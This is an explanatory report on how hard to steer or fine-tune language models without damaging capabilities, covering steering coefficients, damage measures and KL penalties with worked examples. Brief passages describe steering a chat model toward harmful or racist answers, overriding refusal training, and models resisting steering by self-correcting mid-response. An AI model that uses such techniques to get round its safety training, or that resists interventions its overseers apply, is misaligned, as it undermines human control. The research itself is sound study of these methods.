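# How hard to push when modifying a language model's behavior without breaking its capabilities

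## What an intervention changes and how damage is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for everything that could come next. Developers almost always change a model after its first round of training and before deploying it, so that it refuses dangerous requests, follows instructions, keeps to a certain tone or stops repeating an outdated fact. Each change carries a risk, because the same parts of the network serve many purposes. A model pushed hard toward cheerfulness may do worse at arithmetic, produce broken sentences or comply with requests it used to refuse. Deciding how hard to push means weighing the wanted change against this kind of harm. That requires terms for describing what an intervention alters inside the model and how to tell whether it broke something.

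### Activations and weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities sum to one and are called the next-token distribution. The software draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A language model computes activations from the text and then uses them to compute the probability of each possible next token. The activation at each position in the text is a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which each layer updates in turn. The layers do this mostly by multiplying vectors by weight matrices, which are big tables of numbers. The weights are set in training and stay the same for every prompt, while the activations change with the prompt. After the last layer, a matrix W turns the final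 activation h into a raw score for each token. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write this whole last step as softmax(Wh + b), where b is a fixed list of offsets.

An experimenter can intervene on the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a steering vector, a direction in activation space associated with some behavior. The vector is multiplied by a steering coefficient, which sets how far the activations move. Removing the vector restores the original model. An experimenter can also change the weights, and the change persists for every later input. Further training changes them gradually, using either written examples (supervised fine-tuning) or rewards for the model's own sampled outputs (reinforcement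 learning). A direct edit computes a change to one or a few matrices, for instance to replace a single stored fact. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also lists prompting as a method. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and adds no vector to the activations, so experimenters often use it as a baseline for the other methods.

In this report, the base model is the model just before the intervention, and both change and damage are measured relative to it. This means a finished chat assistant can be a base model, although elsewhere the term often means a model with no instruction training.

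### Dose, gain and damage

Dose, gain and collateral damage are easy to confuse. The dose is what the experimenter applies, such as a steering coefficient, or a learning rate and a number of training steps. The gain is the change in the behavior the experimenter wanted to change. Collateral damage is any unintended loss or change elsewhere, usually called forgetting when training causes it. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) measures gain as the change in accuracy on the target task after training, and collateral damage as the "drop", the average fall in accuracy across a set of other tasks.

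Steering strengths can't be meaningfully compared across methods because they are, in effect, in different units, so a higher strength in one method need not produce a larger gain than a lower strength in another. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on two small Gemma models from Google and picked the strength with the best overall score for each method. On the smaller model, a plain difference between average activations with and without the concept did best at a strength of 0.8 and raised the expression of the target concept by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 2. A vector learned from preference data did best at 14 and raised it by 0.92. A third method, which adapts its push from token to token, did best at 2 and raised it by 1.31.

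Even within one method, the scale of the coefficient can differ between behaviors. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward dozens of behaviors, one at a time, and fitted a line relating each behavior's judged score to the coefficient. The slope is a dose-response rate, the change in score per unit of coefficient. But the range of coefficients that left the text intact varied with the steered behavior, so they multiplied each slope by the width of its range before making comparisons.

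Stronger steering also does not always do more damage. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), accuracy on a knowledge test declined as the steering coefficient grew in magnitude, but only by 1 to 3 percentage points over the whole range. For two of the vectors, accuracy on a commonsense test was marginally higher with some steering than with none. Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering improved some scores it did not target. Those improvements vanished or became losses when they reversed the steering direction, so the effect of weak steering depended on its direction.

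An intervention can also cause damage well before the text becomes incoherent. Ong and colleagues used only coefficients that produced no degenerate output, but found that steering one behavior had a significant side effect on the other in 33% to 50% of the behavior pairs they tested. Nobody would mind some of these changes, but they still count as collateral damage because the experimenter did not ask for them.

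### Three ways to measure damage

The easiest measure to compute is the model's loss on ordinary text written by someone else. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Steering by Influence* (2026) defines the cross-entropy loss of a sequence as the sum of these terms, but the average per token is more convenient for comparing models. If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the average loss is 1.386 nats, using natural logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. Here it is 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If perplexity on general text rises after an intervention, the model has become worse at predicting such text. This measure needs no answer key and picks up small shifts,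 but it averages over many easy tokens, so it can hide serious damage in a narrow area. Perplexity can also mislead when it is measured on text that the changed model wrote itself, because repetitive text is easy to predict and can score very well.

Benchmarks test particular abilities. The most common is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from abstract algebra to law. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured forgetting with MMLU and five other tests, including HumanEval (writing code), IFEval (following exact instructions) and TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods). Accuracy is easy to understand, but it is noisy. A score of 66% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a one-point drop may be chance unless the experimenter compares the original and modified models question by question. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona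 Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's MMLU score can stay steady despite a large shift in which requests it refuses.

For open-ended writing, researchers usually have a second language model score the output for coherence or fluency. This score should be separate from the score for the wanted behavior. Otherwise, according to *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, fragments that merely relate to the concept and the instruction can score well while making no sense to a person. Yang and colleagues score concept, relevance and fluency from 0 to 2 and combine them with a harmonic mean, which they set to zero if any of the three is zero. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

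These measures overlap only partly. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) applied Auto Steer, Goodfire's automatic steering tool, to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters while it answered MMLU questions. Compared with asking for the behavior in the prompt, steering raised the behavior score from 2.98 to 3.34, but coherence fell from 4.62 to 2.24 on a five-point scale and accuracy fell from 66% to 46%. Across individual responses, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.30. Some of the 20-point drop in accuracy may reflect formatting errors rather than lost knowledge, because responses without a properly marked answer counted as wrong.

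### KL divergence

Benchmarks and judges look at consequences. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures the change in the model's probabilities directly. For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters because KL averages the log ratio of their probabilities, weighted by the first distribution. Forward KL, KL(base‖changed), averages over what the base model would produce, while reverse KL, KL(changed‖base), averages over what the changed model produces.

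Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and an intervention moves their probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| Token | Base | Changed | Term in forward KL | Term in reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 | −0.1682 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 | 0.1216 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 | 0.1386 |
| Sum | | | 0.085 nats | 0.092 nats |

Forward KL is closely tied to perplexity because it is exactly the increase in average loss on text drawn from the base model. In this example, the loss is 0.802 nats for the base model and 0.887 for the changed model, so the forward KL is 0.085 and perplexity rises from 2.23 to 2.43.

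The two directions are nearly equal here because the change is mild. They differ more when a token's probability falls or rises sharply. If it falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the token's term is 0.46 in the forward KL and close to zero in the reverse KL. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.1, these values swap. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reverse KL heavily penalizes a new model for putting substantial probability where the reference model put little, while forward KL penalizes it for giving low probability to outputs that were likely under the reference model.

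Two models can have a small divergence per token and a large one per response. Entesari and colleagues show that the reverse KL of a whole response is the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over the partial responses that the changed model would write. At 0.092 nats per token, a 200-token response has a divergence of about 18 nats. A KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response, and which prompts it was measured on.

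Papers disagree about which KL divergence is "forward" and which is "reverse", so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name. Shenfeld and colleagues use "forward" for KL(base‖changed), which, measured on the new task, was the best predictor of forgetting among the quantities they tried. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, call the same order "reverse" and the opposite order "direct". *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) puts the fixed distribution first and the distribution being trained second in the forward direction, but the choice of fixed distribution also varies between papers. In *CPGD* (2025), a method for stabilizing reinforcement learning, it is the model from the previous training step. For Chen and colleagues, it is the ideal model for the new task, so a low forward KL means that the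 model has learned the task but does not show how close it has stayed to the starting model.

### The size and shape of a weight change

When an intervention changes a model's weights, the difference between the new weights and the old is also a matrix. The Frobenius norm measures the total size of this change as the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, the same way the length of a vector is calculated.

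This doesn't measure how the change is spread out, which requires singular vectors. Any matrix can be split into separate channels, each with an input direction, an output direction at right angles to those of the other channels, and a strength. The directions are the singular vectors and the strengths are the singular values. The matrix turns an activation along a channel's input direction into one along its output direction, multiplied by the channel's strength. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. The rank is the number of channels with nonzero strength.

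A change with one channel of strength 3 and a change with nine channels of strength 1 both have a Frobenius norm of 3, because that norm equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. But their spectral norms are 3 and 1, and their ranks are 1 and 9. A cap on the Frobenius norm therefore treats the two changes alike, while a cap on the spectral norm favors the spread-out one and a cap on rank favors the concentrated one.

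The same tools can bound the effect of a push on the activations. If a steering vector u is added just before the last matrix W, Entesari and colleagues prove that the reverse KL divergence for the next token is at most half the squared spectral norm of W times the squared length of u. With a spectral norm of 2 and a push of length 1, the limit is 2 nats. This is a worst-case limit, and a push that raises every token's score by the same amount changes no probabilities, however long it is, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

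### Trade-off curves

Nearly every method has a strength setting, so a single result shows its effect at only one strength. To draw a trade-off curve, the experimenter varies the strength, measures gain and damage each time, and plots one against the other. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) plots a personality score against perplexity. Training has several settings that interact, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models and kept the Pareto frontier, the runs that no other run beat on the new task without forgetting more.

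Suppose method A changes 60% of responses as intended and lowers accuracy by 2 points, while method B changes 80% and lowers it by 5. These results don't show which method is better. If B is turned down until it also changes 60%, it is better at that level if accuracy falls by 1 point, but worse if it falls by 4. The ranking can also depend on the size of the change, because one method may do less damage for small changes while only the other can reach large ones. In the Auto Steer comparison, Sprejer and colleagues ran each method at only one setting. Steering changed behavior more than prompting did but damaged capabilities far more, and it remains unknown whether weaker steering would have matched prompting with the same damage. The choice of setting can matter a lot. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the models' own correct answers, a high learning rate led to good scores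 on the target task but severe forgetting. A rate ten times lower caused less forgetting but never reached the same scores, even with more passes over the data.

A curve is still only as useful as its measure of damage. Yang and colleagues plot the unweighted average of eleven kinds of degradation, and report that the ranking of methods varies by kind. Someone who cares mostly about refusals or mathematics could reasonably draw a different curve from the same experiments and choose a different method.

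The five main approaches each limit something different. Users of steering coefficients limit the length of the push on the activations, which they set directly and can undo at any time. Supporters of KL penalties limit the change in output probabilities because the outputs are what people encounter. Trust regions limit how far each training step can move the model from the version just before it, on the theory that training goes wrong when a single step is too large. Locality constraints let the target change as much as it must, provided that unrelated inputs still get the same answers as before. LoRA users, who train a small add-on to frozen weights, can limit the add-on's rank, on the reasoning that an update with few independent directions has less room to overwrite what the model already knows.

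## Steering coefficients limit the size of the push

The most direct way to limit an intervention is to cap the steering coefficient, a single number that the user can change from one request to the next or set back to zero. Finding the vector takes example texts and some runs of the model, but no training. Yang and colleagues were otherwise unimpressed by activation steering, but they saw its adjustable strength as a reason to use it, since a higher coefficient can produce strong effects.

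### Building and adding the vector

The usual recipe is a difference of means. The experimenter collects some texts that show the behavior and some that don't, runs the model on all of them, and records the activations at one layer. The steering vector v is the average activation for the first group minus the average for the second. While the model runs, the software then replaces each activation h at that layer:

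h ← h + αv

Here α is the steering coefficient. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) with the behavior and (1, 1) without it. Then v is (3, 0), and a coefficient of 0.5 moves an activation of (2, 5) to (3.5, 5). A negative coefficient pushes activations away from the behavior. When the texts come in matched pairs, researchers call the method contrastive activation addition.

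Experiments differ in how they compute the steering vector and where they add it. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) used 500 generated texts for each side of the contrast, averaged the activations over every token, and added the vector at every position in the prompt. Steering still worked when they used only ten texts per side. Other researchers record activations only at the last token of each example, or add the vector only at certain tokens, which is closer to a locality constraint.

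### Why a small push can be worth its cost

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) argued theoretically for moderate steering in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. They found that the gain grows in proportion to the length of the steering vector, while the damage grows with its square.

For the gain, they score each answer +1 if it shows the wanted behavior and −1 if it doesn't, and call the average B. They assume that steering moves the model's final activation in a direction that separates the two kinds of answer by some margin. Each unit of coefficient then adds at least a fixed amount to the log-odds of a wanted answer, which gives

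B ≥ tanh( sα + artanh(B₀) ),

where B₀ is the base model's score and s is a slope that depends on the model and the margin. If the base model gives the wanted answer 25% of the time, B₀ is −0.5. With a slope of 0.5 and a coefficient of 2.5, the formula guarantees a score of about 0.60, or the wanted answer about 80% of the time. The curve is nearly straight in the middle and flattens as B approaches 1.

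They measure damage by the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question, and assume that the push adds random noise to the scores of the most likely answers. This noise does harm because softmax exponentiates the scores, so a rise adds more weight than an equal fall removes. If one wrong answer's score rises by 0.5 and another's falls by 0.5, their weights are multiplied by 1.65 and 0.61, for an average of 1.13. If the noise doubles, the average is 1.54. The wrong answers' excess weight rises from 0.13 to 0.54, so doubling the push roughly quadruples the damage.

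As an invented example, let a steering coefficient α improve the target behavior by 10α and damage capabilities by 2α², measured in the same units. A coefficient of 1 brings a gain of 10 and damage of 2. The net benefit, 10α − 2α², is greatest at α = 2.5, where the gain is 25 and the damage 12.5. At α = 5 both are 50, and any stronger push is worse than no steering. Whenever the gain is linear and the damage quadratic, as here, the break-even coefficient is twice the best one. The best coefficient also depends on how much weight the damage gets relative to the gain, which no theorem can determine. Someone who gives the damage twice the weight would count it as 4α² and should stop at 1.25.

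The two results are also weaker than this arithmetic suggests. Wolf and colleagues prove a lower limit on the gain and an upper limit on helpfulness. The upper limit on helpfulness gives only a minimum for the damage, so a small push could do much more. This limit also holds only with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of leading answer tokens, which is 80% for the ten or so tokens they suggest. The claim that small pushes do little damage therefore has to rest on experiments.

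They ran their experiments mainly on Llama 2 models with 13 billion parameters. They steered the version without safety training away from harmful and racist answers, and the chat version toward them. A coefficient of 2.5 was enough to turn the average behavior score from negative to positive in every case. At that coefficient, the probability of correct answers on MMLU subjects such as international law and medical genetics had fallen only moderately. Scores on a coding test also peaked near zero steering and fell in a curve away from it. The theory matched the shapes of the curves better than the sizes of the effects. Fitting the behavior curves required a slope between 0.5 and 3, but a direct estimate from the activations gave only 0.1 to 0.4.

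### What steering does to the probabilities

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out how the coefficient affects each token. They used a simplified language model that assigns each context its own vector h and multiplies h by a matrix W to get the token scores. They assumed that concepts are non-overlapping sets of tokens and that the model fits its training data perfectly.

Under these assumptions the effect of adding αv has an exact formula. Every token z has a number M(z), its average log probability in the contexts that show the concept minus its average in the contexts that don't. M is positive for tokens that belong to the concept. Steering multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM) and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

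p_α(z) = p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·e^(αM(z′))

The table applies this formula to an invented vocabulary of four tokens, steered toward joy.

| Token | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ecstatic | 2 | 1% | 8% | 31% | 85% |
| happy | 1 | 9% | 25% | 38% | 14% |
| table | 0 | 50% | 52% | 28% | 1% |
| gloomy | −1 | 40% | 15% | 3% | 0% |
| Both joy tokens | | 10% | 33% | 69% | 99% |

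The probability of "happy" rises and then falls, even though the word belongs to the concept. A token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the whole distribution, and that average climbs as the coefficient grows. It passes the M of "table" early and that of "happy" later. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token's probability has a single peak, except for the tokens with the highest or lowest M, and that tokens outside the concept peak before tokens inside it. So over some range of coefficients, the concept's tokens have become more likely but the model doesn't yet put nearly all its probability on one or two of them. The peaks also sit at different coefficients for different contexts, so no single coefficient is best for every prompt.

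The combined probability of the concept's tokens follows a simpler, S-shaped curve that only rises, slowly at first, then faster, before leveling off near 100%.

The damage appears in the cross-entropy loss on ordinary text. For small coefficients, the increase is

ΔCE ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²,

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the tokens that the unsteered model would produce, averaged over contexts. In the example the variance is 0.446. At α = 0.5 the formula predicts an increase of 0.056 nats, and the exact figure is 0.060. At α = 2 it predicts 0.89 and the exact figure is 1.15, so the square law is already slipping. Variance matters because an equal boost to every token would change nothing. This also means that two vectors of the same length can have quite different costs. There is no term in plain α because a perfectly trained model sits at the lowest possible loss, and a small step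 in any direction from a minimum costs almost nothing at first.

In the stripped-down model, the loss would keep rising as the coefficient grows. In real transformers it levels off, because they rescale the activation to a standard size just before the final matrix. Once αv is much longer than the rest of the activation, the rescaled result is practically v alone. The model then gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the prompt was, and increasing the coefficient further changes nothing.

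### How well the theory fits real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil, lying and mathematics. The prediction about loss matched the results best. On a million tokens of web text, the loss curved upward on both sides of zero and flattened at large coefficients in all the models. The rise and fall of individual tokens also appeared consistently, though steering in early layers often promoted tokens unrelated to the concept. They measured MMLU accuracy for the concept "evil", and it fell as the coefficient grew.

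The S-shaped curve was less reliable for whole concepts. The experiment used 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, and a second language model judged whether the concept was present. Most curves were S-shaped, but those for harder concepts such as lying were messier. Some dipped in the middle because punctuation had become the most likely next token. One early spike for "evil" appeared because the judge model had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, and stricter instructions removed most of it.

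The judge also counted any word linked to the concept, even in nonsense, so a high score didn't guarantee the wanted behavior. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) studied steered summaries. Scores for staying on a chosen topic rose up to a steering strength of 2, but at 5 both those scores and the quality of the text fell.

Neither main assumption holds for real models, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues say of the first. Contexts mix several concepts, and nobody could list the tokens that make up a concept like honesty. This may matter less than it seems, because the proofs mostly rely on a weaker condition, that M is positive for the concept's tokens and for no others.

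The assumption of perfect training matters more, because the claim that steering always harms performance depends on it. A model that is imperfect at some task isn't at the minimum of its loss there, so a small push could improve it if the direction happens to lower that loss. This would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that weak steering raised some scores it didn't target. The square law is probably best read as describing average loss on broad text, where trained models are close to their minimum, so it doesn't imply that every task gets worse.

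### Choosing a coefficient

A raw coefficient is hard to interpret without the lengths of the steering vector and the activations. Activations in a transformer tend to grow from layer to layer, so a push that overwhelms an early layer may have little effect in a late one. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore reports the relative strength of a push, which is its length divided by the average length of the activations at that layer. A push of length 4 has a relative strength of 0.5 where the average activation length is 8, but only 0.1 where it is 40.

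This ratio tracks at least one kind of damage well. Raj steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters toward and away from seven behaviors. In the settings chosen to lower scores on three benchmarks by no more than 3 points, the rank correlation between relative strength and the rise in loss on Wikipedia text was 0.82. But the ratio doesn't determine which value to use, and Raj still had to choose the layer and the coefficient separately for each model and behavior.

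Steering Llama 3.1 8B toward the Eiffel Tower gives a rough idea of how hard to push. The vector came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognizable things. The best results came when the push was about half as long as a typical activation at the steered layer. Even then, a judge model rated the output only about 1.0 out of 2 for including the tower and 0.8 out of 2 for fluency.

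Features of this kind also allow clamping, which holds a feature at a fixed value instead of adding the same amount to it each time. Anthropic used clamping in 2024 for Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which the model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping varies the length of the push so that the feature always ends at the chosen value, whereas adding a fixed amount can leave the feature far too high if earlier text had already activated it. On the Eiffel Tower task, clamping produced more references to the tower than adding did, without hurting fluency. *AxBench* found the opposite on Gemma models. The models, features and concepts all differed, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

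Most experimenters choose the coefficient with a sweep, trying a range of values and keeping the one with the strongest effect that still leaves the text acceptable. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, did this in two stages for 36 writing styles on two models. They first tried whole numbers from 1 to 5 at two layers, with five test questions for each combination. They then searched within 0.5 of the best coefficient in steps of 0.1. At both stages they kept the setting that produced the most of the wanted style while average coherence was at least 75 out of 100. Earlier work had generally used a floor of 50, which let through more repetition and incoherence.

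Other sweeps test different coefficients and use different checks on quality. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) tried 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and required a setting to keep at least 80% of the unsteered model's score on a knowledge test. Each value is ten times the one before, so the best coefficient could easily lie between two of them. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) steered a Llama model toward seven kinds of question and drew the results as a continuous line only where fluency and format scored above 4 out of 5. Quality broke down at smaller coefficients for questions about causes or evidence than for the other kinds.

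A coefficient that passes the sweep may still fail on new questions. Raj allowed a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of the three benchmarks and required the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within that limit. He then froze each chosen coefficient and tested it on new questions, across 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction.

| Allowed loss | Combinations with any steering | Passed on new questions |
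|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

A setting passed only if it kept both its effect on behavior and its benchmark scores. At the strictest limit, the effect on behavior held up in 23 of the 24 cases, so the failures came mostly from benchmark scores. Some of those failures may be statistical noise, since a true loss of one point is hard to confirm with only 1,200 to 1,500 new questions per benchmark. That uncertainty is still a practical obstacle to promising a loss of under 1%.

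Taimeskhanov and colleagues draw a two-step rule from their theory. The experimenter first finds the largest coefficient the model can take before it clearly degenerates, meaning its probabilities concentrate on a few tokens or its output stops depending on the prompt. Within that range, the experimenter picks the coefficient that brings out the concept most while keeping the rise in cross-entropy below a threshold, which the experimenter still has to choose. The square law can shorten the second step. If a coefficient of 1 raises the loss by 0.02 nats, a coefficient of 2 should raise it by about 0.08, provided both coefficients are still near zero.

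### A narrow window that moves

The range of coefficients that change the behavior without ruining the text is often narrow. On the Eiffel Tower task, no coefficient worked for both the prompt "Who are you?" and a request for business ideas. On the first prompt, a coefficient of 8 made the model describe itself as a large metal structure, while 11 produced repetitive gibberish. On the second, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 worked.

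For some inputs, a stronger push only makes things worse because the steering vector moves them in the wrong direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that 29% to 43% of samples moved away from the intended behavior, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector. On the six datasets that were hardest to steer, the share was around half. Changing the size of the coefficient won't correct the direction for these inputs, and the average effect can look good despite them.

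The usable range of coefficients also depends on the behavior. Braun and colleagues steered summaries written by thirteen models. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, summaries steered for sentiment matched the reference summaries about equally well at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Steering for toxicity substantially lowered quality at strengths above 1 but produced hardly any toxic text until about 2, which left practically no usable range. Safety training is the likely reason, since coefficients strong enough to override it also broke the writing.

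Above a strength of 2, the models first invented facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that weren't in the article. At higher strengths, they repeated words related to the target. A coherence floor won't necessarily filter out the invented facts, because a false summary can still be coherent.

Subbiah and colleagues found that some styles had no good coefficient. Bullet points and a formal tone worked well on both models, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the least effective on both. Coefficients tuned on short questions didn't work reliably for writing summaries and emails. Many styles became much weaker on those tasks, although the tweet style became stronger. So a coefficient chosen on one task needs to be checked again before it is used on another.

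### Whether the window closes in larger models

If larger models resist steering more, the window could shrink until it disappears. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, added a refusal vector to chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the matching answer changed. They summarized the largest effect at each size with a curve:

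y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x),

where x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. But a curve with three adjustable constants can pass close to almost any three points, so the formula is little more than a description of three measurements. The experiment also covered only one behavior, and it didn't sweep the coefficient. It shows that a standard push had less effect on larger models, which leaves open whether a stronger push would have worked without damage.

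The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* measured the window of steering strengths that change a model's answer without breaking its capabilities. It tried to steer Gemma 3 models of several sizes to call a caracara, which is a falcon, an owl. The steering vector was the difference between activations at the words "owl" and "hawk". At each strength, the post recorded how often the answer mentioned an owl and how well the model did on coding problems. Small models gave the wrong answer while they could still write code. Larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer, so they had no usable window. On two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, the window also shrank as model size increased.

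This evidence is thin because it comes from three questions, five simple coding problems and the most basic kind of steering vector. In the comments, the author thought that a specific false fact might be an especially hard target, and that a lack of skill at steering might have contributed. The author also suspected that larger models store facts more redundantly, which would make those facts harder to override with one vector.

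Larger models may also correct themselves. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and sometimes saw them stop, write something like "wait, that's not right" and return to the question while the steering was still on. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters did this openly in 3.8% of cases, and smaller Llama and Gemma models did it less often. Turning off 26 internal features cut the rate of repeated attempts by 25%. Open recovery is too rare to eliminate, by itself, the range of coefficients that change behavior without breaking capabilities.

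Braun and colleagues found the opposite trend on a wider range of models, spanning three families and 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models responded more strongly to steering and stayed coherent at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones. Braun and colleagues suggest that the larger models' extra layers help absorb the disturbance. Large models still have an upper limit, though. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), uniformly steering a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model raised cross-entropy and lowered coherence at high coefficients.

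Different targets may explain the difference. Braun and colleagues mostly changed the tone, topic or reading level of a summary, and a model has no strong tendency toward one over another. The caracara test pushed against a fact that larger models have presumably learned better. But this doesn't explain why Ali and colleagues found that pushing a chat model away from refusal, against its safety training, worked better than pushing it toward refusal. Settling the question would take full coefficient sweeps on the same behaviors in models of many sizes, with each push measured relative to the model's activations. None of these experiments did that, and none used a model with more than 70 billion parameters.

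## KL penalties limit the change in outputs

KL divergence depends only on the probabilities the model gives to text, so unlike a steering coefficient, it has the same units whether the change came from a steering vector, a training run or an edited weight. Supporters of KL limits also argue that limiting changes in output covers everything that can affect users, regardless of what happens inside the network.

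Tracking KL during training also takes little extra compute. The software already computes the new model's probabilities, so it needs only one extra pass through the base model to get the base model's probabilities. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) points out that with LoRA, that pass can use the same model with the add-on switched off.

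### The penalized objective and its solution

Reinforcement learning usually subtracts KL from the reward instead of setting a hard cap. Training then maximizes

E[R] − β · KL(π‖π_base),

where R is the reward for a response, π is the model in training, π_base is the base model and β is the penalty weight. This is the reverse KL. For each prompt, the best possible model gives a response y the probability

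π(y) = π_base(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula has the same form as the one for steering in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, with 1/β in place of the steering coefficient and whole responses in place of tokens. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds, so the optimum changes only what the reward gives a reason to change. A response that the base model would never write stays at zero.

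Suppose the base model gives the right answer 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.5, the right answer's weight becomes 0.1 × e² = 0.739. The wrong answers keep their total weight of 0.9, so the new probability of a right answer is 0.739/1.639, or about 45%.

| β | Probability of the right answer | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 nats |
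| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 nats |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.96 nats |

A model that always answered correctly would have a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The rarer the behavior was at the start, the larger the divergence needed to make it certain. If the base model gave the right answer only once in 1,000 tries, a β of 0.2 would raise its probability to just 0.13, and always answering correctly would require a divergence of 6.9 nats.

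The solution depends only on R/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β copied from a project with a different reward scale is therefore close to meaningless. Adjusting β until the measured KL reaches the intended level is safer.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that the optimum's gain in average reward is exactly β times the sum of the forward and reverse KL. In the example with β = 0.5, the two divergences are 0.29 and 0.41 nats, and half their sum is 0.35, which equals the rise in average reward from 0.10 to 0.45. They also estimate the best possible trade-off curve between reward and KL from the base model's own samples, before any training. On a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to that curve.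 Two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of it, so two models with the same KL can have gained quite different amounts of reward.

### Tokens and whole responses

Computing the exact KL for whole responses would require a sum over every possible response, so the software estimates it from samples. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, which gives the reward once, at the end of the response, but applies a penalty to every token. The penalty is β times the log of the token's new probability divided by its old one. In the earlier three-token example, this log is 0.69 nats for token C, which rose from 0.1 to 0.2, and −0.34 for token A, which fell from 0.7 to 0.5. Averaging the logs for all three tokens, weighted by the changed model's probabilities, gives the reverse KL of 0.092.

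Another estimator is r − 1 − ln r, where r is the old probability divided by the new one. It has the same average, is never negative, and varies less from sample to sample. For tokens C and A, it gives 0.19 and 0.06.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that two estimators with the same average can still train a model differently. Adding the log ratio to the reward pushes the model in the correct direction for whole-response KL. If the log ratio is instead differentiated as part of the loss, the push averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the model. The second estimator, which GRPO usually puts in the loss, made training collapse at least partly when it was added to the reward. It was stable in the loss, but there it amounts to penalizing the forward KL of each token, which is a different penalty from the one in the objective.

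They compared the two stable arrangements by training Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. At a β of 0.05, putting the log ratio in the reward gave higher scores than the other arrangement. The relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. A larger β lowered scores in both arrangements.

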